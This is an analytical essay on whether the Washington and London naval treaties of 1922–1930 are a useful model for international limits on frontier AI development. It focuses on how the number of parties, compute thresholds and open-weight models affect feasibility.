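# The number of parties in interwar naval limitation and in AI development

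## What did the naval treaties limit, and why compare them with AI?

Between 1922 and 1936 five governments limited the size and number of their largest warships by treaty: the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. All five had fought on the winning side of the First World War, and the three strongest had begun racing to build battleships almost as soon as it ended. The treaty the five signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 nearly halted that race for about ten years. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite it, some as a model for limits on AI and others as a warning against such limits. A common objection to the model is that only a few governments had to agree to naval limitation, while a great many people and organisations develop AI.

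### Capital ships and the Washington limits

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the official British printing, defines a capital ship as "a vessel of war, not an aircraft carrier, whose displacement exceeds 10 ...", or one that "carries a gun with a calibre exceeding 8 inches". Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Since that weight changes with the load, the negotiators specified that it be measured with crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water aboard, but no fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

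Admirals ranked navies by these ships because nothing smaller could stand up to one in a gun battle. They believed that the fleet with more of them could drive a weaker fleet into harbour and then use the sea freely. The ships also took years to build, and few countries had factories that could make the armour and heavy guns. The French government disliked the ranking. When it ratified the treaty in August 1923, its representative declared that the agreed tonnages did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship.

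Quantitative limits capped each navy's total tonnage in a type of ship. Qualitative limits applied to individual ships, so no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty also named the seventy capital ships that the five navies could keep at the start.

| Party | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ships kept at first | Tonnage of those ships |
|---|---|---|---|
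| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 10 | 221,170 (metric) |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | 182,800 (metric) |

The ceilings give a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. They applied to replacement tonnage, the new ships that would take the place of old ones, so the ratio described the fleets planned after replacement. At the start, Britain had about 80,000 tons more than the United States. The replacement timetable called for both navies to have fifteen ships by 1942, and fifteen ships of 35,000 tons total exactly 525,000 tons, the ceiling for each navy. Japan's ceiling of 315,000 tons allowed nine ships of that size.

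Aircraft carriers had total ceilings of their own. Any other warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could build as many of these as it wanted. Three later conferences tried to close that gap or to keep the system alive:

- Geneva, 1927: the United States, Britain and Japan tried to cap cruisers and smaller warships, and failed to agree.
- London, 1930: the same three governments capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy accepted only parts of the treaty.
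- London, 1935–36: Japan walked out, and the United States, Britain and France agreed limits on the size of ships but none on totals.

### Parties and shipyards

A party is a government that has accepted a treaty's obligations. A non-signatory is any state outside the treaty, whether it refused to join, left later or was never invited.

There were five parties only if the British Empire counts as one. The treaty counted it that way and gave it a single tonnage limit, although delegates signed separately for Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India. It also listed the battlecruiser *Australia*, which belonged to the Australian navy, among the British ships to be scrapped.

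Only governments signed the treaty, but it limited what shipbuilders in their countries could build. Many battleship yards were private companies, and some also built for foreign navies. Each government promised that nobody would build a capital ship above 35,000 tons "within the jurisdiction of" any party, so a British yard with an order from a South American navy faced the same limit as a yard working for the Admiralty. The government also had to tell the other parties promptly when a yard signed such a contract and when it laid the keel, and to supply the ship's dimensions. It could not sell or give its own warships to a foreign navy, or take over in wartime a ship that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done much the same in August 1914, when it seized two battleships that British yards were finishing for the Ottoman Empire. Both ships, renamed *Agincourt* and *Erin*,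 are on the treaty's scrapping list.

Five governments could make these promises because it was hard for anyone to build a battleship without them. A battleship stood for a long time on a slipway in a port, where local law applied, and only governments could buy one. The peace treaty of 1919 already restricted what Germany could build, which left the five in control of nearly all the other yards in the world that could produce a modern capital ship. Each government could stop work on a ship simply by cancelling the order or forbidding the export.

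AI companies are in roughly the same position as the shipyards were, in that governments can regulate them but they are not parties. On 29 September 2026, six American firms signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". An accord like this may change how the firms behave, but it puts no obligation on any other government, and the American government has promised nobody abroad that the firms will keep to it.

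### Frontier models, open weights and compute thresholds

Current AI models consist largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by running a very large amount of computation over training data. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability of its time. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

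Open weights make it harder to count the actors in AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) explains that training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power (compute), but using the finished model takes far less. A group that could never have trained the model can therefore run it, and adapt it cheaply, once it has the weights. This can happen against the developer's wishes, as when somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA language model on the message board 4chan after Meta had tried to restrict access to it.

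Some lawmakers have defined frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A compute threshold is the closest equivalent in AI law to the 10,000 tons in the Washington definition.

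Compute is a less steady measure than tonnage. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If progress in today's models ran at that pace, then after two years a training run just below a fixed threshold would achieve what had once taken about six times as much compute. The California legislature seems to have expected this kind of problem. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

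Naval negotiators had to revise their definitions too. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan laid down a small carrier, the *Ryujo*, designed to displace less than that. The 1930 definition, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covers any ship built specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

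A harsher view is that AI offers nothing suitable to measure. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank, uses the Washington treaty to argue against any binding deal with Beijing. It holds that nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that tracks its capability, and concludes, "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." This is a fair point about parameters, but it has less force against training compute, which the current proposals would cap. If it also proved right about compute, the number of parties would hardly matter, because two governments would have as much trouble as twenty agreeing on what to limit.

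### The argument from numbers

Proposals for an AI treaty are now fairly detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a halt to work on AI far beyond human ability until developers can do it safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, borrows its method, an upper limit on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and surveys earlier agreements, including the Washington treaty. Governments have done much less. In early October 2026, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In late November, he and President Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, although neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump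 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That understanding covers only the use of AI, and no treaty yet limits its development.

The argument about numbers is that limits on AI are less feasible than limits on battleships were, because naval limits could be negotiated and checked among a few governments, while AI has many developers in many places. Lamberth and Scharre state the general rule: "The fewer countries necessary, the better." They add that because AI is so widespread, numerous actors would have to agree before any regulation could succeed. An earlier paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), gives part of the reason. Arms agreements are harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology, and when one actor's defection (breaking or leaving the agreement while others keep it) gives the rest a motive to follow. Both works make the point about military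 AI, and neither treats the difficulty as insurmountable.

The argument contains three separate claims, and any of them could be wrong while the others hold.

The historical claim is that the small number of parties mattered in 1922, but there are other explanations of the treaty. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that it became possible when political incentives shifted, because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. Chris McGuire, a former American arms-control official, emphasises the balance of strength. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that rivals have limited strategic weapons when they were already at parity or when one had concluded that it could not win. His cases are American and Soviet or Russian, but the reasoning carries over to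 navies. The dates somewhat favour such explanations. The same five naval powers were there in 1919, when the race was on, and in 1922, when it stopped, so their number cannot explain the timing. The small number may still have been necessary for the deal, and this weaker claim is more plausible.

Another claim is that the number of parties that matters for AI is large. The total varies greatly depending on whether one counts governments, companies, or everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Nobody at Washington needed to count shipyards, because governments answered for them. If governments can answer for AI companies in the same way, the relevant number may be quite small. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the United States and China as the dominant powers in AI, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that rising training costs are concentrating the most advanced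 work in a handful of rich companies. Finke assumes a wider agreement, between China and all the members of NATO, and still allows for capable states outside it. Open-weight models fit the naval pattern worst, because a government could keep a promise not to hand over a battleship but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

The remaining claim, the strongest of the three and the one people most often leave unstated, is that nothing can substitute for small numbers. An agreement does not need everyone's signature if the outsiders cannot do much harm. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), this could be true of AI if states outside the agreement were cautious enough, far enough behind, deterred, or blocked in some other way. Controls on advanced chips might help block them. Lamberth and Scharre think that even controls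 that let some chips through could work, because training a leading model takes a great many chips at once. They also recall that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could work out the terms of an agreement together, which made it easier for other countries to follow. The Washington treaty had a modest substitute of its own in its rules on shipyards, which prevented a navy that had signed nothing from ordering a 40,000-ton battleship from a British or American yard.

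## How did five governments reach agreement in 1921–22?

Eight great powers had large battle fleets in 1914, but by 1921 war and revolution had eliminated three of them as naval competitors. Germany sent most of its modern ships to internment at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, where their crews sank them in June 1919. The peace treaty then allowed Germany 108,000 tons of active warships of all types and 36,000 tons in reserve, according to Joel Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and Russia had collapsed into civil war.

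When the conference opened on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, explained to the delegates that President Harding would have liked to invite every power, but that the five "control in the main the armament of the world" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921).

The war had also removed an opponent of disarmament. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions on the subject, and Hughes recalled that before the second, the German government had declared itself "absolutely opposed" to discussing it. So the 1921 talks had fewer great powers to satisfy than those of 1907, and did not include the one that had refused most firmly. The comparison cannot show which change helped more.

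### The battleships outside the five

Around 1922, six other states had modern capital ships, meaning ships of the type that followed the British *Dreadnought* of 1906, with a main armament entirely of heavy guns.

| State | Modern capital ships | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Russia | 4 | One burnt out in 1919, the rest in poor repair |
| Spain | 3 | In service, but very small at about 15,500 tons each |
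| Argentina | 2 | In service |
| Brazil | 2 | In service |
| Chile | 1 | In service, after wartime use by the British navy |
| Turkey | 1 | A former German battlecruiser, damaged by mines in 1918 and out of use |

That makes thirteen ships totalling a little under 300,000 tons, and only the Chilean one had guns larger than 12 inches. (A fifth Russian battleship lay in French custody in Tunisia.) *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, the official report of New Zealand's delegate (Salmond, 1922), puts the seventy ships that the five treaty navies kept at 1,786,390 tons. Seven of the French and Italian ships were of an older type, so the like-for-like comparison is sixty-three against thirteen.

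No navy outside the five had more than four of the thirteen ships. The South American governments had bought theirs mainly in response to one another. None of the five powers needed a promise from Spain or Argentina before it could safely scrap a battleship, and nobody at the Washington conference seems to have asked for one.

### Hughes's opening offer

Most delegates expected a speech of welcome, but Hughes read out a plan to stop all building of capital ships for at least ten years and to scrap many that existed or were under construction. He named the ships to be scrapped. The plan applied to the United States, Britain and Japan. He proposed settling the tonnage of France and Italy later, because the war had affected their navies in unusual ways.

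| | New ships to scrap | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage in Hughes's offer | Tonnage finally given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 415,000 |

The final tonnages come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Japan was also to abandon eight ships it had planned but not begun, and Britain had already scrapped some of the older ships on its list.

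Hughes based the plan on existing strength, counting unfinished ships according to how far work on them had gone. Because the proportions followed from this rule, he could present them as a measurement of the three navies as they stood, and anyone who wanted a different figure had to explain why the measurement was wrong. Because he named the ships, each government could also see at once what the other two would lose. The United States would lose the most, 45 percent of the total, and Salmond reports that it had already spent 332 million dollars on its fifteen new ships.

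Secrecy also helped. Because the conference met in Washington, American officials could settle their policy without sending telegrams about it abroad. According to *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2016), Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, had to work out his country's response while he waited to reply. The admirals had no time to organise against the plan before the newspapers praised it.

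### Parity between Britain and the United States

The offer would eventually give Britain and the United States equal fleets. This was a large concession for Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy, but Balfour accepted it three days later. He attached a condition, which became important in December, that Britain remain free to build cruisers and other smaller warships.

British ministers doubted that they could do better by refusing an agreement. The economy had shrunk by 9.7 percent in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023), and the press was attacking the cost of new warships. Austen Chamberlain, a senior minister, thought the Americans, with their greater resources, "would outstrip us in the race". Harding was counting on this fear. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told Hughes before the conference that they would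 talk sweetly at first, but that if the others refused they would say "God damn you, it's a race!"

The fleets were also not yet equal. Britain began with the larger one, and Ferris finds that both navies privately thought the treaty had left Britain notably stronger at sea.

### Japan's ratio and the Pacific bases

Japan objected to Hughes's offer of 60 percent of the American tonnage because its naval staff wanted 70 percent. The American battle fleet would be two-thirds larger than the Japanese fleet at 60 percent, and about 43 percent larger at 70 percent. Planners in both navies expected a war to begin with the American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight a major battle near Japan, and the Japanese thought they might lose that battle with 60 percent.

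Hughes and the Japanese also disagreed over the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as an unfinished ship, but the Japanese considered it finished and wanted to keep it. From 12 December, Hughes, Balfour and the Japanese navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, discussed the ship in private at Hughes's house. The only other person present was a British official, Maurice Hankey. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Hughes said that if Japan kept the ship, Britain and the United States would "have to build".

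Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and scrapped two old ones, and Britain gained the right to build two new ships, after which it would scrap four. The tonnage ceilings rose by 5 percent from the original plan's 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Because the ratio was fixed, an exception for one government meant new terms for every other government. Three navies could make the adjustment in a few days of private talks, but each additional navy in the ratio would have had its own claim to compensation.

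The 60 percent ratio survived because Kato obtained something else for it. He asked that the three powers leave their island bases and fortifications in the Pacific as they were. An American fleet that arrived in the western Pacific without a well-equipped base could not easily repair its damage or replenish its supplies, so the freeze gave Japan through geography some of the safety that its naval staff had sought through tonnage. The clause is Article XIX in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). It applied to the following places:

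- the American islands in the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii;
- Hong Kong and the British islands east of 110 degrees east, a line that left Singapore free, with exceptions for Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada;
- Japan's outlying islands, including Formosa, the Kuriles and the Bonins.

According to the historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, Japan could hardly invade the eastern Pacific with 40 percent fewer capital ships, and the United States would find it extremely difficult to operate in the west, where Japan was left in control. The bargain worked because the two sides feared different things. If they had discussed only tonnage, any gain for Japan would have been a loss for the United States.

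The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921 was another side payment, a concession on one subject made to win consent on another. Britain and Japan had been allies for twenty years, and Americans worried about having to fight both. The new treaty replaced the alliance with a promise by the United States, Britain, Japan and France to consult in a crisis. This let Britain and Japan end their alliance without either appearing to desert the other. Hughes brought France in over British objections, to soothe French pride. The French then opposed letting Italy join, so a concession meant to please one minor party could also give the other a reason for resentment.

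### What the codebreakers told Hughes

The Americans were reading Japan's telegrams during these talks. Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking bureau, the "Black Chamber", with money from the State Department and the Army. It deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. The valuable ones were Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, which showed that the government would accept 60 percent if it had to. In Ferris's account, Hughes knew from this that he only had to hold his position and the Japanese would give way.

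Ferris doubts that the telegrams decided the outcome. Britain and the United States both insisted on 5:5:3 and were in a strong position to get it, and the *New York Times* had already guessed how far Japan would retreat. The telegrams made Hughes certain of it, which had some value because the Japanese had hinted that they could go no lower than 70 percent, and a less confident negotiator might have offered them 65.

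Learning a government's minimum through codebreaking is easier to use against one hard bargainer than against several. By early December Britain had accepted its figure, and serious talks with France and Italy had not begun. Only Japan was holding out, over a single number, the ratio, so Hughes could wait for Tokyo to yield without upsetting a bargain with anyone else. When several governments hold out together, knowing each one's minimum is less help, because a concession to one may raise what another demands. In 1921, for example, Italy's minimum was whatever France received. France's leaders did not settle their minimum on submarines until late December, so codebreakers could not have learned it earlier.

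More delegations also mean more codes to break and more cables to tap. Yardley's bureau could seldom read secret British messages. The British could read the main American and Japanese codes, but the traffic between Tokyo and Washington did not pass over cables they controlled. When London hosted the 1930 conference, British codebreakers apparently read the messages of all four visiting delegations, but France and Italy still rejected the main limits.

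### The terms for France and Italy

On 15 December Hughes told the French and Italians that the other three governments had decided to allow them 175,000 tons of capital ships each. The French had been waiting for a month. When they complained about their exclusion, Hughes had told them, "Fear nothing and wait, France will be satisfied".

The French were not satisfied. They claimed the right to replace ten battleships with ships of the maximum size, which came to 350,000 tons. Their navy's orders were to demand at least equality with Japan and to refuse equality with Italy. The French cited their country's prewar position, its losses in the war and the size of its empire.

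A French limit of 350,000 tons would have affected the limits for other countries. The Americans had at first given France the same tonnage as Japan, but the British wanted a fleet equal to the French and Japanese fleets combined. With Japan at 315,000 tons and France at 175,000, the combined total was 490,000, within the British limit of 525,000. With France at 350,000, it would have been 665,000. Italy wanted equality with France at the lowest possible level, so a higher French limit would also have raised the Italian one. This is the clearest case at Washington of additional parties making the limits harder to set.

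Hughes responded by writing directly to the French premier, Aristide Briand, on 16 December, bypassing the French delegation. He told Briand that the agreement among the three larger powers depended on France and Italy. According to a newspaper report of the time, *A Frank Statement* (Papers Past), he wrote that Italy would present no difficulty once France had agreed. He added that France would do better to rebuild the country than to build battleships. Blatt, in Goldstein and Maurer, takes this as a thinly disguised financial threat, because the United States was France's largest creditor. Briand gave way on 18 December.

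Briand had conceded very little. In 1920 the French naval staff had chosen lighter ships over battleships, to protect troop convoys from North Africa against Italy. Briand thought 350,000 tons excessive, and his navy minister later told a defence council that he would not "spend one centime" on the battleships that the treaty allowed. Equality with Italy worried the French more, but they expected Italy to be too poor to build up to the limit. France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships when the treaty came into force.

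Briand's condition was that the ratio must not apply to smaller warships. France asked for 330,000 tons of light surface ships, more than the 270,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers that Hughes's plan had allowed Japan. It also asked for 90,000 tons of submarines, as much as the plan had allowed each of the two strongest navies, those of Britain and the United States.

The British reacted angrily, because German submarines had come close to cutting off their food supply in 1917. They wanted to abolish submarines. Salmond records their argument that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with an average of nine or ten German submarines operating near its coasts. Hughes called the French position disappointing. *Balfour's Straight Talk to France*, from Papers Past, reports Balfour's announcement that Britain would build whatever smaller ships it thought fit. The treaty therefore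 set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and cruisers became the main subject of dispute for the rest of the decade.

The French demand ended the attempt to limit smaller ships in 1921, but Britain, the United States and Japan might well have failed to agree even without France. Balfour had asked for freedom to build cruisers in November, well before the French named their figures, and the Geneva talks of 1927 failed even though France and Italy did not take part.

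### Three parties or five?

The main bargain was among the American, British and Japanese governments. The congressional resolution that pushed Harding into calling a conference had asked him to approach Britain and Japan. Hughes's plan covered the same three navies, and their representatives settled the ratio in his house. Only these three countries scrapped ships at the start or accepted the freeze on Pacific bases. France and Italy received their figures after the others had agreed. They could argue about the figures but had no part in choosing the method that produced them.

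France and Italy still had to sign, and this gave France more influence than its fleet would suggest. Britain had to compare its navy with those of its European neighbours as well as those of Japan and the United States, so it could not accept a fixed total while France remained free to build battleships. France used its ability to withhold its signature, and got a treaty that did not restrict the ships it cared about. Italy accepted Hughes's figure at once because it gave Italy equality with France. It is fair to call the talks "a three-party negotiation with two additions", as long as one adds that France's signature required a substantial concession.

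### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, thinks the negotiations mattered less than this account implies. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (2022), he argues that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided at home. In 1919 the British cabinet had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and cuts followed. Congress wanted a balanced budget. Kato had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he admitted that Japan could never afford it and that he wanted to scrap the plan "when given a chance". When Harding sent the treaty to the Senate, he remarked that it accorded with the senators' own "expressed wish".

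This explanation has considerable merit. It accounts for France's conduct better than any explanation based on the number of parties, since France gave up battleships it did not intend to build but refused to give up the ships it wanted. It also fits American conduct after 1922, when Congress paid for so few new ships that, by Ferris's estimate, the actual ratio among the three navies moved towards 5:4:3, with the United States in second place.

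But Costlow also argues that Britain and Japan negotiated because they feared American shipbuilding, which is hard to reconcile with the first argument. If Congress was certain to stop building, they could have waited. Evidently they were not certain that it would. Japanese naval officials advised Kato that if the talks failed, the naval race would become more intense than before and Japan could not win it. Maurer and Maurer think that a British or Japanese refusal would have allowed Harding to push a larger navy through Congress. Each government's readiness to cut therefore depended partly on what it expected the other two to do, and the three could settle those expectations by treaty but not by setting their budgets separately.

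Without a treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan would probably all have built fewer battleships than they had planned. The United States would probably still have finished some of its fifteen, because a few were already more than 60 percent complete, and Britain and Japan would then have had to decide whether to respond. Shortage of money explains why the governments were willing to stop building, but not why they agreed on a 5:5:3 ratio, a freeze on bases and a list of ships. It helped that the three men who had to settle those terms could meet in one house.

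## What changed when smaller warships were added to the talks?

Cruisers, destroyers and submarines cost far less than battleships, and more countries could build them. The Netherlands, Spain and Sweden built all three types in their own yards between the wars, and Denmark, Norway and Finland built submarines. Weaker navies also relied on these ships. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, the French and the Japanese in particular used the lack of limits on cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer capital ships. To extend the Washington limits, Britain and the United States therefore had to ask other governments to restrict the ships they were building in place of battleships.

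The type of weapon a treaty limits affects whose consent it needs, much as the level of a compute threshold affects which AI developers a rule covers. A government can safely cap its own ships only if it can accept whatever the navies outside the treaty might build. In 1922 Britain could ignore Spanish and Argentine battleships but not French submarines. Time magazine argued in 1927 that the other powers could not seriously limit submarines, or the ships they used to hunt them, without France and Italy, because those two countries depended on submarines.

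### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on smaller warships. Members of Congress were pressing him to pay for more cruisers, and a treaty offered a cheaper way to keep up with Britain. France and Italy declined. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, explains that neither would limit all its ships unless governments also limited armies and air forces. Italy showed some interest in attending if the Americans first agreed that it should have parity with France.

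The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June 1927 without France or Italy, so they did not have to satisfy either country's claims. The talks still ended without a treaty on 4 August, because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers built and building, 1926 | 40 (334,560 tons) | 63 (380,670 tons) |
| Position at Geneva | 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each country, later at most 400,000 | 70 cruisers, or 462,000 to 596,000 tons by various estimates |
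| Preferred type | 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns | 7,500 tons or less with 6-inch guns |

The Admiralty wanted twenty-five cruisers to work with the battle fleet and forty-five to protect merchant ships. It expected twelve of the forty-five to be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving thirty-three to cover 80,000 miles of trade routes, or about one ship for every 2,500 miles. British officials believed they needed the forty-five whatever the size of other navies. They could have so many only if the ships were small. Within the American ceiling of 300,000 tons, seventy cruisers would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each.

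The American navy had few overseas bases and plenty of money, so it preferred fewer, larger cruisers with long range. It also had a reason to distrust the British proposal to allow only 6-inch guns on most future cruisers. As U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings pointed out that summer, Britain had forty or more liners and other large merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in wartime. These converted ships would be more useful if cruisers had nothing heavier.

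A cap on total tonnage alone would not have satisfied the British, who feared that every navy would then build its cruisers up to the maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, forcing Britain to do the same. They wanted a separate, low limit on large cruisers, the type the Americans most wanted to build.

Hughes's ratio suited battleships, which existed mainly to fight one another, but a navy's need for cruisers depended partly on how much trade it had to protect. The Admiralty proposed to allot trade-protection cruisers according to how much merchant shipping each country had at sea. By its own calculation, this would give Britain 70 cruisers in total, the United States 47 and Japan 21. The formula was defensible, but the Americans were unlikely to accept it as neutral because it gave Britain about 50% more cruisers than the United States.

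Japan tried to mediate. By mid-July its delegates and the British had worked out a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. Britain would have twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan eight. William Bridgeman, the navy minister who led the British delegation, thought the Americans might agree. But in London the head of the navy, Admiral Beatty, rejected the plan and refused to accept American equality in every class of ship. The British cabinet called its delegates home, and they returned with a revised offer that still restricted new small cruisers to 6-inch guns. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, replied that he could not accept this restriction, although he saw "no insuperable difficulties" in the rest.

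Geneva is the clearest evidence in the naval record that having few parties is not enough to secure an agreement. Only three governments took part, and one of them was looking for a compromise between the other two.

Hall gives several other reasons for the failure. Before the conference, neither government had asked the other what it needed, and admirals dominated both delegations. Hall also suggests that the absence of France and Italy may have done harm. They might have helped Japan to mediate, or opposed Britain and the United States so strongly that the two drew together. These possibilities are speculative, but they suggest that removing a difficult party does not always make the others easier to reconcile.

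The following year, an agreement between just two governments, Britain and France, made relations worse. They privately agreed to propose limits only on cruisers with guns above 6 inches and on submarines above 600 tons. This would have left Britain free to build small cruisers and France free to build small submarines, while limiting the large cruisers that the Americans wanted. In return for French support, Britain stopped objecting to the French army's large trained reserves. The American government rejected the plan, and in February 1929 Coolidge signed a law for fifteen new cruisers.

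### The Anglo-American settlement of 1929

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister in June. Both wanted to spend less on warships and were willing to overrule their admirals. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments had concluded from the failed talks at Geneva that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, likewise thinks the failure helped prepare the way for the next conference. MacDonald spent the summer negotiating with the American ambassador, Charles Dawes, while the admirals supplied figures but did not take part in the negotiations.

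In July MacDonald reduced the British claim from seventy cruisers to sixty. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, objected that this was still more than the fifty-two Britain had in service. In August MacDonald lowered it to fifty, fifteen of them with 8-inch guns, and this broke the deadlock. A fleet of fifty would come to about 339,000 tons by the end of 1936.

The remaining dispute was over how many 8-inch cruisers the United States could have. The Americans asked for twenty-three and then twenty-one, and MacDonald wanted eighteen. He told Dawes that he was worried about Japan, not the United States. Japan was asking for 70 percent of the American figure, and 70 percent of twenty-three is sixteen, one more than Britain would have. So even in talks between two governments, a third government's expected demand limited what they could agree on.

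Gibson had suggested in April that the two sides use a "yardstick", a formula that would convert the age, size and guns of different ships into a common unit. Nobody had worked one out, though he told a British official that it was ready in the president's safe, and American admirals doubted that anyone could. Hall concludes that the politicians reached a settlement by ordinary bargaining and used the yardstick to justify it.

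By mid-September the two navies differed only over whether three of the American cruisers should carry 8-inch guns or the United States should build about four smaller ones instead. MacDonald visited Hoover in October, and the president hinted that he would accept eighteen large cruisers. They did not settle the point, but they announced that their navies would be equal in each class of ship by the end of 1936, and that they wanted to abolish submarines. Britain then invited France, Italy and Japan to a conference in London. MacDonald was already prepared for France and Italy not to agree. In June he had written that if a conference of five powers broke down, one of three should follow at once.

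The same two governments had failed to agree in 1927, so the number of parties cannot explain their success in 1929. By then, Britain had accepted twenty fewer cruisers, and political leaders on both sides had taken charge of the talks.

### The London limits of 1930

The London conference lasted from 21 January to 22 April 1930. The treaty divided cruisers into two groups, which naval writers call heavy and light, according to whether their guns were larger than 6.1 inches. The United States could have more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones, which suited both navies. The limits for the end of 1936, as printed by NavWeaps, were as follows:

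| Type | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The American cruiser total was 323,500 tons and the British total 339,000. The United States could also replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. Replacing all three would raise its total to 338,998 tons, two tons short of the British figure. The treaty thus kept a kind of yardstick, in effect valuing a ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light cruiser.

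Japan again asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage. The American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo found a way to give it most of what it wanted. Japan accepted 60 percent in heavy cruisers, but the United States promised to delay its last three, so until 1936 Japan would have 108,400 tons against 150,000 American tons, or 72 percent. Japan also obtained 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. In March, Stimson warned the Japanese that Britain and the United States might sign a treaty without them, and Hall believes this forced Japan to accept the terms.

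Britain and the United States tried to abolish submarines but failed. Both had large surface fleets and merchant ships to protect, and little use for submarines themselves. The French navy minister, Georges Leygues, replied that submarines were the cheapest means of defence and the only protection lesser navies had against a long blockade. Japan also refused to give them up.

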